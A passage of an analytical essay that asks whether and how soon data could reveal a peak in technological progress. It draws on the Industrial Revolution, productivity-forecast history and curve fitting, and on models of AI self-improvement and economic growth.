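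The rate of progress in this example is the same every year, so by the peak definition there is no singularity. The jump comes from the scale people use. But Sandberg adds that a machine's effect on the world might also follow the exponential, in which case the jump would be real. For instance, a machine slightly worse than the best mathematicians might prove nothing new, while one slightly better might settle problems open for decades.

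Sandberg's model puts all abilities on one scale. But in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney say that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, machines pass people at different times in different tasks, with Go in 2016 as one example. Many small jumps spread over decades would feel more ordinary than the one big jump in the model.

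People also get used to what machines can do. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman writes that in the singularity "wonders become routine." He describes how quickly people go from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel.

If people's expectations rise in proportion to the level of technology, they feel the relative rate of progress. Every year on an exponential curve would then feel the same. Near a peak, the feeling could be quite misleading. In the earlier example, the absolute rate peaks 55 years after the relative rate. Old people in that later year would remember progress as having been twice as fast in their youth, even though more technology was being added that year than in any other.

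### What economists missed in the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the best historical test, because historians agree that it changed the world and can read what clever people wrote during it. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), the historian E. A. Wrigley calls it "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". He writes that an ordinary person in England in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear that a more important one was happening at home.

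The leading economists of the time, including Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, also dismissed the possibility of the sustained growth that followed. They had a good argument. Production requires labour, capital and land. People can increase the first two, but the amount of land is fixed, and in their day nearly everything came from it, including food, wool, timber and the charcoal for smelting iron. A growing economy therefore had to use poorer land or work its existing land harder, and the returns to both labour and capital would fall until growth stopped. Ricardo thought the laws of nature made this limit permanent.

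They did see that economies could grow for a time. Smith in particular stressed the gains from dividing work into specialised tasks. But *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* finds no systematic treatment of capital and technical change in these economists' work, although the subject later became central for Karl Marx. They expected growth to end in a "stationary state". John Stuart Mill still expected this in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), though he rather welcomed it.

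They overlooked coal. In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley calculates that smelting iron with charcoal on a mid-nineteenth-century scale would have required covering all of Britain with woodland. Coal came from underground, so it removed that limit, first by providing heat and then, through the steam engine, motion.

The growth of coal use in England had no clear starting date. Consumption per head doubled roughly every fifty years for three centuries, or about 1.4 per cent a year, which is too slow to notice from one year to the next. This growth fits the curve in Kelly's argument, since people in 1650, 1750 and 1850 could all look back on much the same growth. Coal's share of the energy supply in England and Wales, however, rose from 11 per cent in the 1560s to half in the 1700s and 92 per cent in the 1850s. Anyone with these figures could have seen that the economy was coming to depend less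 on the land for energy, but historians worked them out only recently.

The economists' mistake was also reasonable. The anthropologist Alan Macfarlane quotes Wrigley's judgement that, until almost the middle of the nineteenth century, people could still sensibly fear that England would stall as Holland had. Every earlier boom had ended. Wrigley therefore sees the main puzzle as why growth did not stop, rather than how it started. People in the early stages of a boom cannot tell, however closely they study the present, whether it will last for centuries or is about to end.

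People were slow to recognise the industrial revolution after it began, but some had named it while growth was still speeding up. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui used the term in 1837 and Friedrich Engels in 1845, although it became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject came out in 1884. According to Wrigley, incomes and life expectancy in England rose much faster after 1850 than before. A peak in the rate of innovation might likewise come long after everyone has agreed that something big is happening.

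### The opposite mistake

People can also believe that their own time is changing faster than any other when it is not. At Davos in January 2018, the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau said that the pace of change had never been so fast and would never be so slow again. In his short essay *The Pace of Change* (2020), the Oxford geographer Danny Dorling replies that change was faster in earlier decades by almost any definition.

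Dorling contrasts his own lifetime with that of his grandparents' generation, who went from the first aeroplane to the nuclear bomb and the moonshot. He is the same age as the Boeing 747 and has used the internet for almost all his working life. He also cites the economist Benjamin Jones's finding that the average age at which innovators begin to contribute rose from 23 to 31 during the twentieth century. He thinks the easy discoveries have already been made and newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. He also thinks people overrate recent change partly because they forget how different the world was just over a century ago, when horses still ploughed most fields in most rich countries.

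This is a fair warning against judging the pace of change by how fast it feels, but "almost any definition" is too strong. The world added more output per year in the 2010s than in any earlier decade, so Trudeau had a case if change is measured by the absolute rate of economic growth. His claim that change will never be so slow again is harder to defend, since it implies that progress will never peak. Comparing lifetimes by their famous machines also favours the early twentieth century, because an aeroplane is easier to remember than many improvements to medicines or software.

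The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson made a similar comparison in an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine and drew a bolder conclusion: "The Singularity has already happened. We missed it." He cites the life of his mother, who grew up in a small Kentucky town, an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city. Music at home meant a piano and sheet music. Then she heard the tenor Enrico Caruso on a record, and after that came the telephone, radio, cars and television. She flew to her son's wedding in three hours, and two weeks before she died she took a call from Thailand. Bisson argues that progress sped up sharply around 1900 and has since slowed, forming an S-curve, and he sees the iPod as only a refinement of the gramophone.

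Bisson's singularity is close to the peak definition, applied to changes in daily life. A later lifetime with more change than his mother's would be evidence against his claim. One life in one town is weak evidence for a worldwide peak, but he may well be right about homes and travel. He seems to be wrong about computers, which he said would never tell people anything that people had not told them to say. Dorling was also sceptical of AI in 2020, calling it largely pattern recognition. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Even that had to compete for attention with several other AI stories that Bauschard (2026) counts in the same week in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, any of which would have led the news a few years earlier.

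Bisson's mother did once notice how much had changed. Near the end of her life, when her mind often went back to her childhood, Bisson drove her past the neon signs on the road around her town, and she asked what had happened there. She had seen each change as it came, and the overall difference surprised her only when she had forgotten the individual changes.

### What do people mean when they say it has begun?

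By 2026, several heads of AI companies had announced that the singularity was under way. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), the scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of them has defined the word. He considers several possible definitions, including superhuman machines, loss of human control and people merging with computers, and argues that none has been met.

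The complaint is a little unfair. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said on a podcast in January that the singularity is a point of no return, like the event horizon of a black hole, according to LaPresse (2026). After Hassabis spoke of the singularity's foothills in May, he told Reed Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that to him the word means "the era that we're in". The next month he predicted that people would recognise the foothills in ten years' time, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported.

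| Claim | Meaning of "singularity" | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Ever faster progress, with AI helping to build better AI | Research that does not speed up; no robots doing real-world tasks in the next few years |
| Musk, January 2026 | A point of no return as AI surpasses humans | People stopping or reversing the development of AI |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | The present era | Little now; in 2036, a decade that turned out to be unremarkable |
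| Altman, July 2026 | Not stated | Depends on the meaning; if self-improvement, AI that still needs people to direct its research |
| Clark, May and October 2026 | A drastic rise in the pace of science and technology | His dated forecasts for 2027 and 2028 failing |

Altman's 2025 essay makes some forecasts that can be tested. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, which have arrived at least in mathematics, and thought robots able to do real-world tasks might come in 2027. But he also expected daily life to feel normal throughout, so ordinary daily life is not evidence against him. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, warns that this could lead people to treat each new AI ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

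Altman's podcast remark of July 2026 is harder to test because he did not say what he meant, although ABC News took it to be about self-improvement. In Fanie van Rooyen's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), two South African experts agreed on a test for whether it had begun but disagreed on the result. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered no, since AI could not yet learn on the run or make itself smarter. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed his own remark. Shivam reports that Russell pointed out that Altman had recently expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

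Musk's point of no return is nearly impossible to test, because nobody having turned back does not show that nobody could. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also in The Week, says that someone who falls into a black hole glides over the event horizon while everything still seems the same. If the comparison holds, Musk could not know that humanity had passed the point of no return. He has also used energy as a yardstick. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Jason Ma, 2026) reports that at the end of January he wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity" and added that humans use much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, as in Murphy's calculation, it would take more than 400 years just to reach a billionth. Musk's record also gives reason for doubt, since he predicted human-level AI by 2025 and then moved the date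 to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

Clark's claim is the easiest to check. In May he forecast that people and AI together would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by April 2027, that two-legged robots would be doing useful work alongside tradespeople by April 2028, and that AI systems would design their own successors by the end of 2028. The first two would be consistent with a faster pace of science and technology but wouldn't measure it. The third is closer to Good's intelligence explosion.

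None of these people uses the peak definition, and often they aren't discussing speed. When *Fortune* ran a package called "Welcome to the Singularity" in November, the three questions in its *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) were about AI's values, merging brains with machines, and consciousness. Under the peak definition, saying that the singularity is here means that progress is now about as fast as it will ever be. Altman predicts in his essay that progress will keep accelerating, which would put the peak in the future.

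## How long would it take for data to reveal a peak?

If a country's trend growth suddenly fell by one percentage point, yearly figures would take roughly ten to twenty years to show it clearly, because recessions, recoveries and measurement errors often move the figures by more than that. A gradual fall would take longer to detect.

Suppose growth in any year is the trend plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Suppose also that each year's noise is independent of the last, and that everyone knows the earlier trend. The average over n years then has a standard error, or typical error due to noise, of 1.5/√n points. A fall of d points reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a result as more than chance, when

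n = (2 × 1.5/d)²

For a fall of one point, n is 9 years. The chance of crossing the threshold by then is only about half, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured fall as to enlarge it. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes about 18 years. A fall half as large takes four times as long to detect.

The table adds two complications. In practice, people have to estimate the earlier trend from a limited record, and the fall may be gradual, like the decline of 0.05 points a year in the example of the two peaks.

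| Change in trend growth | What people know | Years to reach two standard errors | Years for an 80 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall of 1 point | The earlier trend | 9 | 18 |
| Sudden fall of 1 point | Only 25 earlier years of data | 14 | 60 |
| Fall of 0.05 points a year | The earlier trend and when the fall began | 22 | 28 |
| Fall of 0.05 points a year | Only the data since the fall began | 35 | 44 |

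Real delays could be longer, because bad years tend to come together. If 30 per cent of each year's deviation carries over into the next, the waits in the first row nearly double, to 17 and 33 years. Checking more often doesn't solve the problem, because a two-standard-error test repeated every year will eventually give a positive result by chance, even if the trend never changes.

A peak in the absolute rate is harder to see than a peak in the relative rate. In the earlier example, the absolute rate peaks when growth has fallen to about 2.25 per cent, so noise of 1.5 percentage points is two-thirds as large as the yearly addition. Judging by the additions alone, people would wait about 38 years after that peak for the shortfall to reach two standard errors, and by then the yearly addition would have shrunk by three-quarters. They could detect the peak sooner by fitting a straight line to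 the falling growth rate, but only if the rate does fall in a straight line.

### How economists missed two turns in productivity

American output per hour grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, by about 1.5 per cent until 1995 and then by about 3 per cent again for a decade. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts that economists made at the time. In early 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, expected long-run growth of 2.8 per cent. It lowered this to 2.4 per cent in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979. Economists in general took about five years to recognize the full size of the slowdown.

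That is close to what the calculation predicts. The fall was about as large as the standard deviation of yearly growth, and economists had about 25 years of post-war data. With those figures, the fall would reach two standard errors after about 5 years, and economists would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it after about 11.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasts well. Each year, the estimate of the trend moves 11.5 per cent of the way towards the latest growth figure. After a sudden shift, the estimate takes about six years to move halfway to the new trend and 19 years to move nine-tenths of the way. A faster rule would reflect real shifts sooner but also react more to noise. When the researchers tried a rule that moves the estimate 22 per cent of the way each year, its estimates swung more than the forecasts had.

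Early data also misled people in the 1990s. In January 1997 official figures put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.7 per cent, which looked like a continued slump. A year later the figure for 1996 was 1.3 per cent, and a year after that it was 2.5, so economists could hardly have seen the revival in the early figures. The Council's forecast stayed between 1.2 and 1.3 per cent from 1995 to 1999, then jumped to 2.0 in 2000, after statisticians had revised the national accounts.

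Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, combined output per hour with wages and consumer spending, which should follow the same long-run trend. Their model assumes that the trend always grows at either 2.9 or 1.3 per cent a year, and calculates the probability of each. Given only the data available at the time, it would have detected the revival of 1997 within two years. The extra series were essential, since in *Tracking the new economy*, an earlier version of this work, productivity data alone gave insufficient evidence of any change in the trend's growth rate.

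Kahn and Rich already knew about the revival when they built the model, so this success is less impressive than it sounds. The next turn was a fairer test. In 2005 the model began to signal a return to slow growth, but the signal faded after statisticians revised wage growth upwards. In November 2006 Kahn and Rich called it a false alarm and put the chance of the slow state below 5 per cent. Yet the alarm may have been right, because Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries.

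Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, estimate that trend growth in American output per hour fell steeply after 2000, and that estimates made at the time were slow to show the fall. They also find that twelve more years of data still leave 36 per cent of the original error variance in the estimate of one year's trend for total factor productivity, and 26 per cent for output per hour. Variance is the square of the typical error, so the typical error is still 60 and 51 per cent of its original size. Uncertainty shrinks faster in a calculation like my earlier one, which assumes a single lasting shift, because each new year of data helps to estimate the same trend, whereas in their model the trend keeps drifting.

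Hindsight can also change how people interpret a figure that has hardly been revised. Official estimates of productivity growth in 2010 stayed around 3 per cent, but the Congressional Budget Office changed its view of how much of that growth was recovery from a recession. Its estimate of underlying growth that year, which excludes the effect of the business cycle, was first 1.2 per cent, later 0.6, and 3.0 in March 2021.

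### Why half an S-curve does not show its top

Early data contain very little information about a logistic curve's ceiling, so fitting one does not avoid the wait. Take two curves that both start with growth of 5 per cent a year, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other of 2,000. When the level is 50, the first grows by 4.75 per cent and the second by 4.875. With yearly noise of 1.5 percentage points, it would take nearly six centuries for that difference to reach two standard errors. When the level is 500, the rates are 2.5 and 3.75 per cent and the same test takes about six years, but the first curve is already at its peak.

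*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that some S-shaped curves grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, it would be impossible to distinguish a low ceiling from a high one, even with unlimited perfect measurements. Assuming a logistic curve removes the ambiguity in theory, but any certainty about the ceiling then depends on that assumption.

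Fits to partial data also tend to err by placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues give forecasts of peak oil as an example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasters expected an imminent world peak, but production kept rising. Modis's estimate for the peak of complexity moved from 1990 to 2015 as he added a milestone, which may show the same tendency.

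Modis knows about this bias, and in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) he advises forecasters to make several fits and keep the one with the highest ceiling. He also offers a rule of thumb based on tens of thousands of simulated fits. If the data cover half the curve and each point is accurate to 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling should be within 20 per cent of the true one, with 95 per cent confidence, although the figure is 90 per cent in the abstract of the original study, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994). The rule is hard to use before a peak, because forecasters need to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve.

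Epidemics are a good test because they peak within weeks, so forecasters soon learn whether they were right. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's Covid-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The curve was already bending, and the model fitted it well. But the plausible forecasts ranged from a flattening to continued exponential growth, and the model gave only a 26 per cent chance that cases would peak at all under the existing measures. Cases peaked around 18 April, less than three weeks later.

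The low probability may have been reasonable, because Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March. A peak in innovation would also be hard to forecast for this reason, since governments and firms can change research spending in response to a slowdown. Even when Castro and colleagues generated artificial data with no errors or gaps, a wide range of futures fitted the data from the growing phase. In their model, a slowdown can lead to a peak or to renewed exponential growth at a lower rate, and the start of the slowdown looks much the same in both cases.

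### A singularity at the edge of the search

Hyperbolas have the matching problem. A logistic fit tends to find a peak near the present, while a hyperbolic fit may find no particular date at all. In February 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen posted *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking attempt to calculate the date from five measures of AI progress. He fitted each with

y = k/(T − t) + c

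where T is the date at which y becomes infinite, and k and c are constants that set the scale and starting level. For four of the five series, the fit kept improving as he moved T further into the future. The "best" date was simply the latest one he had allowed the computer to try.

The reason is that a hyperbola far from its infinite date is almost a straight line. If t counts years from the start of the data, the first part of the formula expands to

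k/(T − t) = (k/T)(1 + t/T + t²/T² + …)

The term that bends the curve is only t/T times as large as the term that gives it a slope. With five years of data (t) and a curve that becomes infinite in a century (T), that is 5 per cent, which a little noise can easily hide. So a series with no visible bend fits a singularity in 2100 about as well as one in 2500 or none at all.

Only one series, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, had a finite best date, which was in 2034. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving steadily while human excitement about them was accelerating. The claim about excitement is a fair description of the paper counts, but the claim about steady improvement doesn't follow from the other series. He plotted one of them, the amount of text a dollar buys from an AI model, on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth.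 Another was a test score that cannot exceed 100 per cent, and a third had only two data points. When a reader found three wrong test scores, Pedersen corrected them, but the date did not change because the test scores had never influenced it.

### Delays between an invention and its record

Statistical noise is not the only cause of delay, because an invention may take decades to affect the figures at all. The economic historian Paul David made this point in 1990 by comparing computers with electricity. Power stations had opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did little for productivity in American factories until the 1920s. At first, owners used a large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

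The patent and productivity records fit that delay, since breakthrough patents in electricity surged about half a century before American productivity did. Anyone who used productivity to date the peak of invention would place it about fifty years too late.

Reorganising a factory can even make productivity seem to fall. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm then assigns ten of them to redesign the work around a new machine. Output falls to 90 units for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the ten workers are creating something valuable. When their design later raises output, measured productivity grows too fast because their work was never recorded as an investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) names this pattern after the shape of the curve, which dips before it rises. The pattern can make measured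 productivity growth peak later than actual productivity growth.

The correction is substantial, but it does not remove the recent slowdown. Counting hidden investment related to computers and software raises American total factor productivity to 15.9 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2017. In the 2018 version of the paper, the gap was already 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004. Corrected productivity therefore grew about 4 per cent more than the official measure over those thirteen years, which adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

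Citations cause a different problem. If an important paper collects its citations evenly over twenty years, a paper published five years ago has received only a quarter of them. A count of highly cited papers will therefore fall towards the present and suggest a recent peak, as a list of milestones can. Researchers can avoid this by counting only the citations each paper receives in its first ten years, but they then have to wait ten years before including a paper, which delays the discovery of a real peak.

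### Four centuries of hindsight

Some disagreements last longer than any of these delays. Economic historians still dispute when sustained growth began in England, even though they have wage and population figures going back to the Middle Ages. The traditional date is around 1800. Other researchers see growth from the 1270s onwards, while in a series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

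*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) dates the start of productivity growth in England to 1600. Its method relies on the fact that more workers on the same land drive wages down. After the Black Death, England's population halved and wages rose; when the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not changed. During the seventeenth century, wages became higher than the old relationship would predict for the population, so productivity must have been growing.

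Growth most likely began in 1600, but the probability is spread over a long period. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 60 per cent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 per cent chance that it began before 1680. These odds matter to historians because neither the English Civil War, which began in 1642, nor the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament, can have started growth that was already under way.

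The rate of productivity growth is also uncertain. The March 2021 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gives 4 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1810 and 18 per cent afterwards. The March 2023 version gives 3 per cent until 1760 and 6 per cent from 1770, and the 2024 revision gives 2 per cent and then 5 per cent. Most of the change in the figure for the later period comes from allowing for capital and for the falling importance of land as coal replaced wood and muscle. The same data on wages and population can therefore imply either a dramatic or a modest acceleration in productivity.

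Slow growth makes such disputes hard to avoid. Growth of two per cent a decade is about 0.2 percentage points a year. With the noise assumed at the start of this section, a change of that size takes 225 years to reach two standard errors.

### A change too fast to miss

A very fast transition would be obvious almost at once. If the world economy normally grows by 3 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, a single year of 10 per cent growth would be more than four standard deviations above normal, and a doubling in one year would be clear without a statistical test.

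In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, Hanson estimates how much warning people would get if a new growth mode arrived as gradually as industry did, allowing for the new mode's faster pace. Within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, the economy would be doubling every year. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold, which is about twenty doublings, or one every five weeks. If the change were as abrupt as the start of farming, there would be even less warning.

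The Foresight essay expresses doubt that the next jump will be as large as the previous two. It predicts that the jumps will get smaller, with the economy doubling about once a year after a transition of roughly a decade. Even in this slower scenario, the change would be clear in the growth figures within a few years.

Even if people noticed the acceleration, growth could peak and collapse before the data revealed the peak. In an economy that doubled every month, a quarterly figure published one month late would describe a period that began four months earlier, when the economy was a sixteenth of its current size.

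### Delay and width

Whether people learn of a peak in time depends on how the delay compares with the peak's width, the number of years for which the rate stays above half its maximum. On a symmetrical peak, half of those years come after the maximum. A delay of twenty years hardly matters for a peak 250 years wide, like the one Modis first fitted to his milestones. If the peak is only ten years wide, the same delay means people learn of it fifteen years after the rate has fallen below half its maximum.

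The delay also grows with the peak's width, because a broad peak falls away slowly. Suppose historians record 40 important inventions a year at the top of a logistic curve. Chance alone would make that count vary by about six, or roughly 15 per cent. The table shows how long the shortfall below the peak rate takes to reach two standard errors if people already know the curve's shape and the height and date of its peak. The last column adds twenty years for historians to recognise which inventions mattered.

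| Width of peak | Delay from noise | Rate by then, as a share of the maximum | Delay with 20 years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 years | 63% | 24 years |
| 100 years | 22 years | 86% | 42 years |
| 1,000 years | 137 years | 94% | 157 years |

A peak ten times as wide takes only about six times as long to detect, so the delay from noise is a smaller fraction of the width for wider peaks. Without the added twenty years, people would recognise all three peaks while the rate was still above half its maximum. Even after adding them, people would recognise the two wider peaks within that period, but the ten-year peak would be long over before anyone recognised it.

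How soon data would reveal a peak depends on its shape as well as its width. Hanson's population-driven peak would be 84 years wide, but it has a sharp corner, where yearly growth in innovation falls from about 2.9 per cent to minus 1.2 per cent. With noise of 1.5 percentage points, this four-point drop would show within a year or two, although people might at first mistake it for a recession. A rounded peak of the same width would take far longer to recognise.

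Faster data would help detect narrow peaks more than better statistical methods would. A three-week spike like the one Clemmensen imagined would disappear inside a single quarterly figure, however accurate the figure was. Detecting it would require something that is measured daily, as electricity use and freight traffic are, and that responds to new technology within days. Inventions, patents and productivity are all too slow.

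## What would a peak driven by AI look like?

A feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems could produce a tall, narrow peak. Capability would rise faster and faster, then level off at some limit, perhaps all within a few years. If each improvement makes the next one harder, or if some essential work stays slow, the peak would be low and broad, and people might not notice it.

### How growth piles up at the end

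*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, studies the most explosive versions of this loop. Let A be the capability of AI systems, by whatever measure, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends only on its current level:

A′ = f(A)

If f(A) is proportional to A, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to A log A, growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. A(log A)² is enough to make A infinite at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth.

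To tell which case applies, add up the time the climb takes. At level A, one more unit takes 1/f(A) years, so the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, growth is singular. The curves in the table all start at 10 and become infinite after ten years, but they differ greatly in how their growth is spread over that time.

| f(A) proportional to | Time left when A has grown tenfold | Time left when A has grown 1,000-fold |
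|---|---|---|
| A^1.1 | 7.9 years | 5 years |
| A(log A)² | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| A² | 1 year | 4 days |
| A³ | 5 weeks | 5 minutes |

An even more extreme case is f(A) = e^A, where the level has only doubled four hours before the end.

No real system becomes infinite, so these differences matter mainly for how growth proceeds before it reaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, the first curve would have about five years of rapid change before reaching it. The A³ curve would rise tenfold over almost ten years, then a hundredfold in five weeks.

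Present trends can't show which curve applies. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) supposes that AI improves exponentially while humans design it and hyperbolically once it designs itself. If capability doubles every 18 months and humans start 100 times ahead, the exponential phase lasts ten years and the hyperbolic phase only about two more. But the exponential phase is equally consistent with many other laws for the later phase. Ord adds that even visible acceleration is weak evidence of a singularity. If monthly growth goes from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and keeps rising by ten points a month, capability never becomes infinite, even though the early months look like the approach to a singularity.

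### A floor and a ceiling

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers work in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability never becomes infinite. The A² rule then gives doubly exponential growth instead of hyperbolic growth. Singular growth requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

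Ord thinks this is very unlikely. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but such short loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better. Designing a better training method takes months, and replacing the lithography that prints the most advanced chips takes decades. He therefore expects growth to speed up while generation times fall, settle into a fast exponential when they stop falling, and flatten as capability nears a ceiling.

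In one numerical example, each round doubles capability. The first round takes a year, each later one is 20 per cent shorter, and no round can take less than a month. After eleven rounds and about 55 months, capability is some 2,000 times its starting level and doubles every month. Without the one-month minimum, capability would become infinite in month 60. With the minimum, and a ceiling a million times the starting level, capability reaches half the ceiling in about month 64. The absolute growth rate peaks then, roughly nine months after the relative growth rate, and stays above half its maximum for only five months.

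Without the ceiling, the absolute rate would have no peak, because capability would keep doubling every month.

As with the loop between people and technology, stronger feedback moves the peak closer to the ceiling. Ord suggests one way to add a ceiling, A′ = f(A) − f(A)²/K, where K is a large constant. The absolute rate then peaks when f(A) is half of K. At that point, A is at 71 per cent of its ceiling if f(A) = A² and 79 per cent if f(A) = A³.

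Progress could stall at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data before AI reaches the highest intelligence that physics allows. A peak caused by the limits of silicon might be only the first of several, since a better kind of hardware could restart the loop.

### Will each improvement make the next one harder?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the loop would be strong enough to produce anything this dramatic. Harris's *Summary* sets out the reasons Thorstad gives in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Easy discoveries come first, so progress takes more and more research. AI development also depends on many components, such as search, computation and storage, and any one that is hard to speed up can hold back the rest. Physical and financial limits also make progress harder.

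Better hardware may not bring equally large gains in intelligence, either. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The chess result is weak evidence because it depends on the Elo scale, as Felten's did, but that objection applies less obviously to weather prediction.

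Whether falling returns prevent an explosion depends on how quickly they fall. Suppose A is the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, and AI does all the research. With a fixed amount of hardware, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. Putting this into a standard growth model, Ord gets

A′ = cA^(1+λ−β)

Here c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The other parameter, λ, is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β.

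The earlier estimates of β from Bloom and colleagues' data imply opposite outcomes. With λ at 1, the figure of 0.2 for computer chips makes the exponent 1.8, so growth explodes. The figure of 3 for the whole American economy makes the exponent −1, so efficiency grows only with the square root of time and gains less each year. Neither figure is for AI research, and Thorstad and his opponents really disagree about the value of β there.

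Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) make the case for explosive growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Their model includes feedback within and between fields of research, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent the singularity if automation spreads fast enough.

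Thorstad also argues that examples of intelligence producing large gains in design show only that the feedback is sometimes strong, whereas an explosion needs it to stay strong. This is a good objection to a long explosion, but a short one could still meet the peak definition. If the feedback stayed strong for three years and then weakened, AI capability could grow faster in those years than in any other three years of its history.

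### The slowest tasks

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, has also modelled what happens when AI speeds up some tasks but not others. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, every product needs many tasks, and abundance in one can't fully make up for scarcity in another. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". If machines did a set of tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise by a factor of

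(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of those tasks in the economy's costs and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinite software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth.

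These figures depend heavily on σ. At 0.75, automating all cognitive work would more than triple output, and as σ approaches 1 the gain grows without limit. The calculation also holds the other tasks fixed, but they would soon stop being scarce if infinite cognitive work included inventing robots.

The full model allows for this, because automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run it with two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than with constant growth. If they improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. By May, Jones had raised the growth figure for 2040 to 13 per cent in *A.I. and Our Economic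 Future* (2026). In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, because automation could come sooner than Jones allows.

The model has a peak when machines can never do some essential tasks, such as calming a confused patient through the night. In the simulation, 3 per cent of tasks are of this kind. Growth rises for decades and then falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at those tasks. In the slower version, growth looks the same for about 75 years as it would on a path to full automation, so growth figures would be almost no help in predicting the peak.

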